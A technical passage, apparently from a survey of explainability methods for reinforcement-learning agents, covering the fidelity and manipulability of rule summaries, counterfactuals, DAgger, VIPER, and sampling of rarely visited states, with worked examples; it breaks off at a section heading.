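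The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features from the defendant's record. They also fitted three rule sets to it as explanations, each allowed to use different features. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the three fitted rule sets, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

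| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both record features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with both record features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, one answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to dismiss, and it appeared even though the instructions warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

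As in the COMPAS case, correlations between features explain the high fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when its fidelity is perfect. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The classifier tests one and the explanation tests the other, so their outputs agree in every case that occurs.

They also give a condition under which misleading rules must exist:

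```
L + 2r + a  ≤  t
```

L is the error of the best unrestricted rules, and r is the error of the best model that imitates the classifier without the forbidden features. The third term, a, is the extra error from also keeping those features out of the rules that explain this imitation. The error the reader will tolerate is t. If L and r are each 1% and a is 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%. Someone could then mislead any reader who is satisfied with 95% fidelity.

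Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program to search for explanations that make a classifier look fairer than it is. It generates many short rule lists that imitate the classifier and scores each on its errors, length and unfairness, defined as the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. They tested it on two random forests, one predicting whether people earn over $50,000 and the other whether offenders will reoffend. For each forest, they generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings, kept those at most half as unfair as the forest, and chose the one that best matched the forest's predictions.

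On the income data, unfairness between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058 at a fidelity of 90.8%. On the reoffending data, unfairness by race fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which is low enough to warrant suspicion.

The unfairness in this study depends only on the predictions, so higher fidelity limits the deception. If the two groups are the same size, changing one prediction among N people changes one group's rate by 2/N. A rule list with fidelity f can therefore change the unfairness by at most 2(1 − f). At 90.8% fidelity this limit is 0.184, which is larger than the fall of 0.072 on the income data. At 99% it is only 0.02. Fidelity does not limit the students' mistake in this way, because that mistake concerned the features the classifier used rather than its predictions.

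The same thing could happen with an agent. If every drop in a warehouse robot's log has yellow tape in front of it, the rule "stop if there is a drop ahead" fits the log perfectly even if the robot is responding to the tape. Such a summary can mislead without anyone intending it to, because when several rule sets fit equally well, a researcher will naturally prefer the one that looks most sensible, which makes the agent look sensible too.

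### Explaining one decision at a time

A common response to these problems is to explain decisions one at a time. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs near one input. The explanation only has to cover that neighbourhood, so it can describe a rare decision as easily as a frequent one. If it uses the agent's own inputs, it can also include the parcel label that the corridor predicates left out. However, a log of 10,000 decisions needs 10,000 explanations, and someone has to know which to read.

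A local explanation is also no harder to manipulate than a global one. For each of 2,634 women whom the income classifier had rejected, Aïvodji and colleagues searched for a rule list that gave her the same result but treated men and women alike among the people in the data most similar to her. At the strongest setting, they found a rule list with an unfairness of exactly zero for every woman. They counted a local explanation as faithful if it matched the classifier on that one person, and many different rule lists can do that.

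A counterfactual is a small change to the situation that would have changed the agent's action. It is harder to fake because it can be tested on the agent itself. Samadi and colleagues start with an agent that acts on images and train a much smaller network to imitate it from a list of objects, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. They then search for the smallest change to that list that makes the small network choose a different action. Finally, they draw the changed scene and check that the original agent also switches to that action.

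In one highway example, the agent was about to speed up, but moving the car in front closer made it change to the left lane instead. This is evidence about causes, unlike a rule fitted to a log, because the original agent changed its action when the car moved.

The last step matters because candidates often fail it. Across three training algorithms and three tasks, between 60.6% and 97.4% of candidates passed. Smaller changes are easier to read, but when the program is set to prefer them, more candidates fail. For one highway agent, the pass rate fell from 97.4% to 22.3%. An earlier method that generates whole images had a higher pass rate on one highway agent, 99.8% against 87.4%, but it altered 99% of the picture instead of 2%, so the reader doesn't learn what made the difference.

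Even a valid counterfactual covers only what the agent would do, and leaves out whether the new action would be better.

### Trees that include value and movement

To restore some of the missing consequences, Bewley and Lawry changed what a decision tree predicts. Their log contains rewards as well as states and actions, in order. For each step, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed, which gives an estimate of the state's value, and records how each feature changed by the next step. An ordinary tree chooses splits that make the actions in each branch more alike. TripleTree chooses splits that also make the values and the changes more alike:

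```
score of a split  =  θ₁ × (action gain)  +  θ₂ × (value gain)  +  θ₃ × (change gain)
```

Each gain is the split's reduction in variety divided by the variety in the whole log, which makes the three gains comparable. The weights θ set how much each gain counts. Each leaf of the finished tree predicts an action, a value and a direction of movement. The program also records how often the agent passes from each leaf to each other leaf.

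The program can produce several kinds of sentence from one tree for the road task. One states that the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. Another states that the car would accelerate to the left if its speed were at least 0.045. A third gives the position and speed at which the value would fall to 0.3 or less.

The method also revealed faults in a trained agent for Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags. The agent approached along a wider curve from the right than from the left, and sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. When tilted, it also tended to overshoot as it straightened up. A rule such as "if tilted right, fire the left engine" would not have shown either problem.

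Adding value and movement to the summary requires a larger tree. The road task has only two features, yet its trees have 200 leaves, and the lander's tree has 450. With equal weights, the tree eventually predicts the car's actions about as well as a tree devoted to actions alone, but it needs more leaves to do so. The difference in accuracy is greatest at 50 to 100 leaves, so adding value and movement would reduce accuracy most in a short summary.

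TripleTree's values are averages of what happened after the agent followed its policy. They can be used to compare states, but not to compare different actions in the same state, so they cannot be used to calculate the gap between actions that defines a critical state.

### Looking ahead with a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing comparison. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) describes SPOT, a method that builds a small tree of possible futures from the current state. SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, counts how often each one comes up, and simulates one step for each distinct action. It repeats this from every new state, to a depth of three. With four possible actions, this takes at most 2,100 draws and 84 simulated steps for one decision.

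The program compares how rewards, estimated values and queues change along the most likely path and along the path that starts with the second most likely action. It then prints TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE as a recommendation for a human operator.

Gozlan and Goldman tried SPOT on traffic lights at one simulated junction. They staged an accident that blocked a lane for ten minutes, far enough back that the queue never reached the agent's sensors. Ten seconds after the accident, the agent strongly favoured keeping the current lights, but SPOT recommended intervening because another phase led to less waiting. SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision, showed nothing unusual because the inputs looked normal.

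This example illustrates the difference between the two methods well, but it is weak evidence that SPOT works. The lookahead covers only 15 seconds, in three five-second steps, and anything later depends on the agent's own value estimates, which come from the same sensors. The published case study has no matching run without the accident, so something else may have caused the recommendation to intervene. Fifty decisions later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT recommended trusting the agent. Gozlan and Goldman plan a user study but have not yet run one.

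The counts in the tree can also mislead. The traffic agent always takes its most likely action, so it would never choose a branch that came up in 30 of 100 draws. When a policy's actions have nearly equal probabilities, the most frequent branch is close to random. Gozlan and Goldman prove that with k actions, the probability that this branch differs from the agent's actual choice approaches (k − 1)/k, or 75% for four traffic phases.

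### Combining a summary with explanations of single decisions

Combining a global summary with local explanations could offset the weaknesses of each. Gozlan and Goldman propose selecting critical states from different traffic conditions and showing the tree for each, but they have not built this yet. Coppens and colleagues suggest another such combination, a hierarchy of general and refined rules.

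A little evidence suggests that such combinations protect readers. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore the bail classifier interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (17%) trusted it, close to the 9.1% among students who saw the classifier's own rules. But the sample is very small, and law students know to ask about race, whereas a reader who has never heard of icy drops will not ask what the robot does at one.

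It would be safer to print the rules' worst errors below the rules than to rely on the reader's questions. The log already contains every decision that the rules get wrong, so a researcher can rank these by the return that the rule's action would lose. The 20 icy drops would then appear as a single entry near the top. The ranking requires an estimate of Q for actions that the agent did not take. A deep Q-network produces such estimates anyway, but they may be poor for actions that it seldom tried, so the top entries are worth checking in a simulator. If the robot never met an icy drop during recording, neither the rules nor the list will include one.

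## Recording states the agent seldom visits

A situation can be missing from a log because it seldom arises or because the agent avoids it. Longer recording will eventually capture a rare situation, but not one that the agent always avoids. To learn what the agent would do there, a researcher has to put the agent in that situation or query its network directly.

### The chance of missing a situation

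Suppose a situation arises in one episode out of every 1,000, independently of what happens in other episodes. The probability that a log of n episodes does not contain it is:

```
(1 − 0.001)ⁿ,    which for n = 1,500 gives    0.999^1500 ≈ 0.22
```

McCarthy and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes in the lava grid, 500 from each of three agents. A log of that size has a 22% chance of missing a situation that arises in about 1 in 1,000 episodes. If only one of the three agents ever got into the situation, the chance of missing it would be 61%. Recording about 3,000 episodes from that agent would bring the chance below 5%, and about 4,600 would bring it below 1%.

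Recording a situation such as the icy drop once is not enough to get it into the rules, because its clause has to correct the rules' predictions on a large enough share of the log. With a simulator, the researcher can raise that share by starting extra episodes in front of an icy drop. The log then overstates how often the agent meets icy drops, so the researcher has to count the added episodes separately when computing percentages.

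### Why a competent agent leaves a narrow record

An agent that balances a pole well keeps it almost upright most of the time. Its log contains thousands of nearly identical states and hardly any in which the pole is falling fast. If the agent never lets the pole get into a bad position, the log contains no recoveries.

In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fitted decision trees to the logs of trained agents on four control tasks. The trees had a depth of 3, so they tested at most three conditions before selecting an action. On three tasks, ordinary trees did about as well as the agents. On the fourth, Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod up and holds it there, the agent's average return was −154 and the tree's was −1,241.

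The agent had learned to slow the rod down before it reached the top, so the log had almost no states with the rod near the top and moving fast. The trees kept swinging the rod through the top at speed, in states for which they had no examples. At the time, Engelhardt and colleagues suspected that the task needed a more complicated function than a small tree could express. In their 2023 paper on oblique trees, they looked instead at the choice of training states, which turned out to be a large part of the problem.

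Recording more episodes from the same agent does not solve the problem of seldom-visited states. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play a Mario game by imitating a planning algorithm that played almost perfectly. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recorded games never showed Mario right up against one. The imitator sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle. Training on more of the planner's games did not improve the imitator's score.

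### Three ways to collect states

The 2023 study compared three ways of collecting states, each with 30,000 samples. The simplest uses the agent's own episodes, as in 2022.

The box method samples states at random. For each input, Engelhardt and colleagues took the lowest and highest values in the agent's episodes, L and U, and the interquartile range IQR, which is the width of the middle half of the values. The box covers every combination of inputs within these limits, except where a task sets tighter ones:

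```
L − 1.5 × IQR   to   U + 1.5 × IQR
```

The program draws points uniformly from the box and asks the agent what it would do at each.

Some of these points are impossible states. Pendulum's inputs include the sine and cosine of the rod's angle, whose squares must add up to 1, so two numbers drawn independently almost never describe a real angle. Engelhardt and colleagues solved this by drawing the angle first and calculating both numbers from it. Other tasks have constraints that are harder to spot. In Lunar Lander, for example, a random point could put the spacecraft high above the ground with one leg touching it. The agent's network still outputs an action for such a state, and the tree is trained on it.

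The useful share of a box also shrinks as the number of inputs grows, which is why *ORCAID* adds noise to clustered visited states instead of sampling the whole space. If the useful range is half the width of the box in each direction, a quarter of the points are useful with two inputs and 0.4% with eight. With 20 inputs, a sample of 30,000 points would probably include no useful ones.

The iterative method adds states that the trees visit when they control the task. It starts with 20,000 samples from the agent's episodes and fits ten trees to them. Each tree then controls the task for 100 episodes. The program randomly picks 1,000 of the states visited by the best tree so far and labels each with the action the agent would have taken. It adds these to the data and fits ten new trees. After ten rounds, the data contains 30,000 samples.

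An imperfect tree helps record states the agent seldom visits because its mistakes lead it just outside the agent's usual path. The tree is likely to reach those states again, and in the next round it has examples of what the agent would do there.

Engelhardt and colleagues also tried two variants. In one, they added only the states where the tree and the agent disagreed, which made no noticeable difference. In the other, they collected states while the agent was still learning and had the finished agent label them. This did not work, even though many of those states presumably resulted from blunders. One possible reason is that a half-trained network makes different mistakes from a small tree.

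### Results on seven tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues fitted trees of depths 1 to 10 on seven tasks and repeated every experiment ten times. A task counted as solved when the trees' average return reached a set threshold, and the table gives the smallest depth at which this happened. "10+" means that no tree up to depth 10 solved the task. Ordinary trees test one input at a time, while oblique trees test a weighted sum of inputs.

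| Task | Agent's episodes, ordinary | Agent's episodes, oblique | Box, oblique | Iterative, ordinary | Iterative, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole with swing-up | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 10+ | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
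| Pendulum | 10+ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Only the iterative method with oblique trees solved all seven. Compared with ordinary trees trained on the agent's own episodes, either change alone improved only Pendulum, from 10+ to 9 with oblique trees and from 10+ to 7 with iterative sampling. A wider range of states seems to help mainly when the model can represent what the agent does in them.

Even with the best method, Pendulum needs depth 5 and 156 parameters, so the suspicion from 2022 was partly right. The agent's policy there is complicated, and the narrow log made it even harder to copy.

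The box method had mixed results. It did as well as the iterative method on Lunar Lander, despite that task's eight inputs, but never solved Acrobot, which a depth-1 tree trained on the agent's own episodes did solve. Acrobot's inputs include the sines and cosines of two angles, so the box contains impossible states, but the study does not establish that these caused the failure. On Mountain Car, Engelhardt and colleagues traced the problem to the agent's network, which had odd patches in regions its episodes never reached. The trees trained on the box copied those patches.

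The three methods used the same number of samples, but the iterative method took much longer to run. One run over all depths of CartPole took about 190 seconds with the agent's episodes, 200 with the box and 2,040 with the iterative method. The iterative method also kept the best of 110 trees, while the others kept the best of ten, so it had more chances to find a good tree by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the main result, because returns generally rose sharply in the first few rounds. On Lunar Lander, the box method also reached depth 2 with only ten trees to choose from.

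The Lunar Lander tree has three questions, each with eight weights and a threshold, and four possible outcomes, each a single action. That makes 31 parameters, compared with the network's 9,797. In a typical landing, the spacecraft soon settles near the boundaries of all three questions, and the tree keeps switching engines to hold it there until it touches down. The boundaries therefore describe a steady descent. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the weights and found that those for vertical speed, tilt and horizontal speed mattered most. Setting the weights for leg contact to zero made little difference.

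### The DAgger loop

The iterative method closely resembles DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. For a rule summary, the loop goes as follows:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Put the surrogate in control and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new surrogate to the whole collection.
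5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in a separate test.

In the Mario game, the first surrogate got stuck against obstacles. The planner labelled those states with the actions that would free Mario, so later surrogates learned from these examples and eventually got past the obstacles. In a kart-racing game, a person steered a car around a track floating in space. Imitators trained only on the person's laps kept falling off, and extra laps did not help because they were too similar. With DAgger and about 1,000 new images per round, the imitator stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

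The program can also let the expert take some of the steps while it collects states. In Mario, on stages about 4,250 long, the average distance travelled was 2,980 when the surrogate had full control from the second round on, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the steps halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that when the surrogate had full control, Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which filled the data with copies of it. The stuck agents in the lava grid probably distorted the wall rule in the same way.

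DAgger aims to reduce disagreement in the states that the surrogate itself reaches, which is the quantity in the milder of the two bounds on lost return. It guarantees only that some surrogate in the series comes close to the best result that any candidate could achieve on the collected states. This limit matters for short rule sets, because if their predicates leave out the goal, even the best candidate does badly. The proof also requires a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice. Tree and rule learners generally lack such a guarantee, so the support for using DAgger with them comes from experiments.

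*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that fitting surrogates only to the expert's states worked less well than DAgger in the environments it tested, although the surrogates almost always matched the expert on simple control tasks. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to build a tree and generates explanations from it, so the explanations are based partly on states that the tree reached but the agent may not have.

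Engelhardt and colleagues' method differs slightly from DAgger. It collects states with the best tree so far rather than the latest one, keeps a random 1,000 of them rather than all, and never lets the agent control part of an episode.

Both methods need more than a log. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) points out that DAgger requires an expert that can give its action in any state, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. A trained network can do this if the researcher has access to it. A researcher with only old logs from a deployed robot is limited to the states in them.

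### A test on a physical pendulum

In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) tried the iterative method on a real machine. A motor moves a cart along a 1.5-metre track, and an aluminium rod just under a metre long hangs from the cart. Every tenth of a second, the agent moves the cart left, moves it right or does nothing. It has to swing the rod up and keep it balanced until step 1,000.

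The agent typically needed 151 steps to swing the rod up, so a full log would mostly record balancing. Trees fitted to such a log failed to swing the rod up. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore kept only the first 350 steps of each episode, a limit they found through extensive trials.

Even with this limit, trees fitted to the agent's episodes rarely got the rod to the top. Returns began to climb after the fourth round of relabelling. The best tree, in round 7, had an average return of 7,595, compared with 7,139 for the agent. By then, 28% of the training data came from states the trees had reached. Performance fell in later rounds, possibly because the trees were overfitting.

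The test shows that the method can work with sensor noise and delays, but the tree's apparent lead over the agent means little, because Engelhardt and colleagues picked the best of ten trees per round by its results in five episodes and calculated its average from those same episodes. The tree is also too large to read as a summary. It has a depth of 10 and, after pruning, 497 questions, which makes it only about 36% smaller than an already small network.

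Repeated trials on a machine are also slow. An episode lasts up to 100 seconds and the rod takes another 90 to come to rest, so ten rounds of 50 episodes could take 26 hours.

Before fitting anything, Engelhardt and colleagues discarded 8 of the agent's 100 episodes. In two of them the rod never properly reached the top, and the other six had unusual returns. The published averages imply that the eight had a mean return of about 3,350, less than half the usual figure. Leaving them out makes sense when the aim is a good controller, but a summary meant to describe the agent should include them because they are the best evidence of how it fails.

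### Visited states and complete strategies

For a small enough problem, a researcher can list the agent's action in every possible state, which gives a complete strategy. Suppose a corridor has ten squares, with the goal on square 7. The agent always starts on square 1 and walks right, so a log of its episodes covers only squares 1 to 6. The shortest rule that fits the log is "always go right", with 100% fidelity. The complete strategy also includes squares 8 to 10, from which the agent walks left, so the rule becomes "go right if the goal is to the right, otherwise go left". The added condition does not raise fidelity on the log, but without it the summary omits the goal.

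In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) built tools that can fit trees to both kinds of data. Their task is to send trucks between shovels and dumping places in an open-pit mine so that the trucks move as much material as possible in a shift. A model checker, which works through all the states of a model, can produce a complete strategy. But when Budde et al. ran one on a similar question, it ran out of memory on all but the three smallest of their seven mines.

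For large mines, they sample strategies instead. Each strategy is a single number, which the program hashes with the current state to choose among the available actions. The program simulates thousands of strategies, repeatedly dropping the worse half until one is left. It then runs that strategy, records the states and actions, deletes duplicates and fits a tree. Deleting duplicates gives a state visited 10,000 times the same weight as one visited once.

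Budde and colleagues note that their tools allow trees from the two sources to be compared on small models, but they do not report a comparison. For sampled strategies, visited states are probably the better choice. The strategy was not selected for what it does in unvisited states, so its actions there are practically arbitrary, and a tree for the complete strategy would have to reproduce them all. A model checker, by contrast, computes a good action for every state it covers, so patterns outside the visited region are more likely to be meaningful.

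The reported comparison is between strategies that use different sets of variables. In a mine with one shovel, two dumps and five trucks, the tree had 269 nodes when the strategy used every variable in the model, including some internal bookkeeping. With only a few chosen variables, the tree had three nodes and amounted to sending each truck to the nearest dump. Because these are different strategies, the figures do not measure how far one strategy can be compressed, but they suggest that a poor choice of variables can make a tree unreadable even when it contains only visited states.

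### Does behaviour that never occurs matter?

One can object that rules fitted to states the agent never reaches describe behaviour that never occurs. The odd patches in the Mountain Car network support this objection. Training does little to make a network's output sensible in such states, so that output may be accidental. A short rule set that uses conditions to describe it has fewer left to describe what the agent does.

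The reply is that "never" applies only while conditions stay the same. Someone may bump into the robot, move its starting point or rearrange the warehouse, and the agent will then act in states missing from its old log. In the corridor, "always go right" fails if somebody puts the agent on square 9. The kart and Mario experiments give this reply some support, since the imitators succeeded only with examples of recovery. However, those imitators got into trouble through their own mistakes, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about outside disturbances.

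This reply does not apply to impossible states, since no disturbance can give a rod an angle whose sine and cosine are inconsistent. A safer way to record a wider range of states is to occasionally replace the agent's action with a random one and record how the agent recovers, because every state recorded this way can occur.

Whether to include the odd patches depends on what the summary is for. Someone who wants to run the rules in place of the agent should leave them out, because copying a bad action makes the rules worse. Someone inspecting the agent before its surroundings change would want to find them. A rule showing that the car would accelerate the wrong way after an unusual push may be the most useful one in the summary.

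| Purpose of the summary | States to record |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent in normal operation | The agent's own episodes, with each state counted as often as it occurs |
| List the kinds of situation it handles | The agent's own episodes, with each distinct state counted once |
| Run the rules in its place | States that the rules reach, labelled by the agent |
| Predict it after a disturbance or change | Episodes in which the agent acts after that disturbance or change |
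| Look for faults | As many reachable states as possible, whether or not the agent has visited them |

The iterative method scores its trees by return, which suits the third purpose, but a higher return does not mean that a tree describes the agent better. On six of the seven tasks, the iterative trees achieved higher returns than their agents, so they must choose different actions in some states.

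A log that mixes sources also needs a separate fidelity figure for each source. By the last round of the iterative method, a third of the data comes from states that trees reached. If a rule set matches the agent in 95% of the agent's own states and 65% of the states the trees reached, its fidelity on the mixed log is 85%. That figure understates how well the rules predict the agent in normal operation and overstates how well they predict it after it has gone off course.

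## Giving weight to decisions that matter

A state can appear in the log without affecting the rules. The summary of the robot that stopped at 20 icy drops in 10,000 decisions had no rule for them, because they made up too small a share of the log. Giving each of those 20 decisions more weight can produce a rule for icy drops.

### How VIPER works

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that weights each state by how much return a wrong action there could lose. They wanted decision trees that a computer could check for safety, and small trees are also easier for people to read. VIPER follows the DAgger loop and adds a weighting step:

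1. Run the agent several times and record each state with the agent's action.
2. Give every recorded state a weight, which is the expected return after the agent's action minus the expected return after the worst possible action.
3. Draw a new sample from the record, in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The same state can appear many times.
4. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the new sample.
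5. Put the tree in control, label the states it reaches with the agent's actions, add them to the record and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best of the trees.

In the notation used earlier, the weight is:

```
weight(s)  =  Q(s, π(s))  −  min(over a) Q(s, a)
```

If the agent always takes the highest-valued action, this weight equals the gap in value between the best and worst actions, the same gap that defined critical states. The return a tree actually loses depends on which wrong action it selects. That is unknown until the tree is built, so the weight is calculated for the worst action.

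### Five states with numbers

Suppose the robot can either drive on or stop, and its log of 10,000 decisions contains five kinds of state.

| State | Times logged | Robot's action | Return if it drives | Return if it stops | Gap | Rows after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 8,000 | drive | 20 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Ice, no drop | 1,000 | drive | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 500 |
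| Painted line | 400 | stop | 19.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Closed door | 580 | stop | 19 | 20 | 1 | 1,450 |
| Ice and a drop | 20 | stop | −100 | 20 | 120 | 6,000 |

The last column is each count multiplied by its gap. The products add up to 4,000, and the icy drop contributes 20 × 120 = 2,400, or 60%. It therefore accounts for about 6,000 rows in a new sample of 10,000.

If every leaf must contain at least 100 rows, a tree fitted to the original log can separate doors and painted lines from the rest, but the 20 icy drops are too few for a leaf, so the tree predicts that the robot drives over the edge. In a tree fitted to the new sample, the icy drop has its own leaf, but the painted line no longer does because it has only 50 rows.

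| Tree fitted to | Fidelity on the log | Fidelity on the new sample | Return lost by its errors on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 99.8% | 40% | 20 × 120 = 2,400 |
| The new sample | 96% | 99.5% | 400 × 0.05 = 20 |

The weighted tree makes 20 times as many errors as the other tree, but in total its errors would reduce the return by less than a hundredth as much.

However, resampling adds no new evidence. Each of the 20 icy drops appears about 300 times in the new sample. The minimum of 100 rows per leaf normally protects against rules based on a handful of cases, but here a leaf with 6,000 rows contains only 20 distinct observations.

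### Why the weights fit the return

Ross and colleagues' second bound on lost return multiplies the share of disagreements by u, the most that any single deviation can cost. Bastani and colleagues instead count each deviation at its own cost. If the surrogate π̂ is in control for T steps, the return it loses is exactly:

```
lost return  =  Σ(t = 1 to T)  E[ Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)) ],   with s the state π̂ reaches at step t
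```

In the robot example, u is 120. If each tree met the five kinds of state as often as they occur in the log, the older bound on loss would be 0.24 per step for the first tree and 4.8 for the second, so it would favour the first tree, which drives over the edge. Weighting each error by the loss it causes gives 0.24 for the first tree and 0.002 for the second.

The same paper gives an extreme example, a corridor with its best exit just before the left end and a nearly equal one at the right end. The agent walks left and takes the best exit. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the agent only once, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always goes right earns almost the full reward, even though it disagrees with the agent at every step until the end. Choosing between them by fidelity would therefore favor the surrogate that always goes left.

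VIPER's guarantee for weighted training holds only for learners with properties that decision trees lack, as does DAgger's. Support for using VIPER with trees therefore has to come from experiments.

### The 2018 experiments and later results

The main test was Atari Pong, in which a player's score runs from −21 to 21. The trees received positions and speeds instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, which counts all errors equally, by looking for the smallest tree from each method that reached each score.

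| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They attribute the difference to better accuracy in critical states. This is plausible, since the weighting is what separates the two methods, but they did not measure accuracy in those states separately. Even the smaller trees are too long to read in full. A tree with 127 nodes has 64 leaves, each corresponding to one rule, and the tree that plays perfectly has 385.

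The 2018 paper's results can be compared only roughly with later work. In Half Cheetah, a task with continuous actions, the paper reports a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 96% of the agent's return, about twice the share that the ordinary trees in *ORCAID* earned. But the agents differed, and the *ORCAID* trees were smaller, at least by that paper's count. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique trees stayed short without any value weights, so tests that combine several variables can shorten a tree, as better weights can.

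### When the values are wrong or missing

VIPER depends on good value estimates. Suppose the robot never drove over an icy drop in training, and its network estimates the return from doing so at 19.9. The estimated gap is then 0.1 instead of 120, and the weighting makes the omission worse by reducing icy drops from 0.2% of the log to 0.12% of the new sample. Overestimating a gap also does damage. If the network mistakenly gives one corridor state a gap of 1,000, that single decision makes up a fifth of the sample.

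When an agent has only a network that outputs action probabilities, with no value estimates for individual actions, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting less predictably, justifies this because it ties an action's probability directly to its value. Under other training methods, the logarithms mainly measure how firmly the agent prefers an action. If the robot stops at a painted line with probability 99.9% and at an icy drop with probability 99%, the weights are 6.9 and 4.6, so the painted line counts about 1.5 times as much as the drop. The substitute fails for a deterministic policy, because the other actions have probability zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

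With a simulator, a researcher can measure the values by restoring a state, forcing each action once and letting the agent finish the episode. If the agent turns out to take the worst action in a state, the formula gives that state zero weight. That makes sense when the tree will replace the agent, because no tree could do worse than the agent there. But it also removes states that are needed in a summary meant to reveal the agent's faults. Subtracting the worst value from the best one, instead of from the value of the agent's action, keeps them in the sample.

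### Counting steps or episodes

Even an ordinary log gives some episodes more weight than others, although nobody chose the weights. If the log has one row per step, an episode of 1,000 steps counts a hundred times as much as an episode of 10. The stuck episodes in the lava grid probably distorted the wall rule in this way.

Suppose a robot completes 99 runs of ten steps each, turning once at a wall in each run. In the hundredth run, it gets stuck and drives into a wall for 1,000 steps. The robot's measured agreement with the rule "turn if a wall is ahead" depends on how one counts.

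| Method of counting | Weight of the failed run | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every step counts once | 50% | 9% |
| Every step counts 1 divided by the length of its run | 1% | 91% |
| Calculate the agreement within each run, then average the runs | 1% | 99% |

All of these figures are correct. The first row shows that someone who looks in at a random moment has an even chance of finding the robot stuck, while the last row describes what usually happens in a run. A warehouse manager would care about both, since a robot that gets stuck in one run out of a hundred may block an aisle for hours. Counting by episode keeps a long failure from dominating the rules, but the rules may then omit it.

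Run length can also distort comparisons between groups of runs. *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games* (Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce, 2023) describes an agent's play as a series of named events and looks for short sequences that lead to some outcome. In Pac-Man, for example, the player can kill a ghost only after collecting a power-up. The paper's program scores each event by the share of successful runs that contain it minus the share of unsuccessful runs that do, and drops events that score below 0.1.

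The unsuccessful Pac-Man runs came from a player that moved at random, and they lasted so long that every one included a power-up. The power-up therefore scored 100% − 100% = 0, and the program would have dropped the one event the strategy requires. Vadakattu and colleagues solve this by cutting stretches out of the unsuccessful runs until their lengths match those of the successful ones. In their illustration, only 20% of the shortened runs contain a power-up, so its score rises to 0.8.

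### Sampling near decision boundaries

Reweighting cannot locate a threshold more precisely if the log has no states close to it. Suppose a self-driving car speeds up whenever the car in front is more than 5 seconds away and slows down otherwise, but its log contains only distances above 9 seconds and below 3. Any threshold between 3 and 9 seconds fits the log perfectly, however the states are weighted.

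Samadi and colleagues make this point about rules fitted to ordinary recordings. They propose fitting the rules instead to counterfactual states, which lie just across the boundary where the action changes. In the example, the program would start at 9 seconds and move the front car closer until the action changed, just below 5 seconds.

Boundary states can also distinguish agents that look the same in a log. In one motorway scene, three agents trained with different algorithms all chose to speed up. When the program moved the other cars, one agent changed its action while the car ahead was still fairly far away, and another changed lanes only when a collision was very close.

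Samadi and colleagues derived rules by converting the changed states into times to collision and fitting a decision tree. They print two of the rules for one agent. The agent moves right if the time to collision is below 7.34 on the left, below 5.96 ahead and below 9.64 on the right. It moves left if those times are below 10.48, 4.23 and 3.5, respectively. If the three times are 5, 4 and 3, both rules apply, even though they prescribe opposite actions. Two branches of the same tree cannot overlap, so the printed versions must have lost some conditions. The first rule also has no lower limit for the right-hand side, so taken literally, it sends the car right even when a vehicle there is about to hit it. Samadi and colleagues concede that the rules simplify considerably, and they report no fidelity for them.

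Boundary sampling and value weighting also emphasize different states. An agent that acts on value estimates changes its action where its two best actions have equal estimates, so near the boundary the estimated difference between them is small. Boundary states are useful for placing a threshold precisely but may be poor examples of decisions with serious consequences.

### Searching for failures

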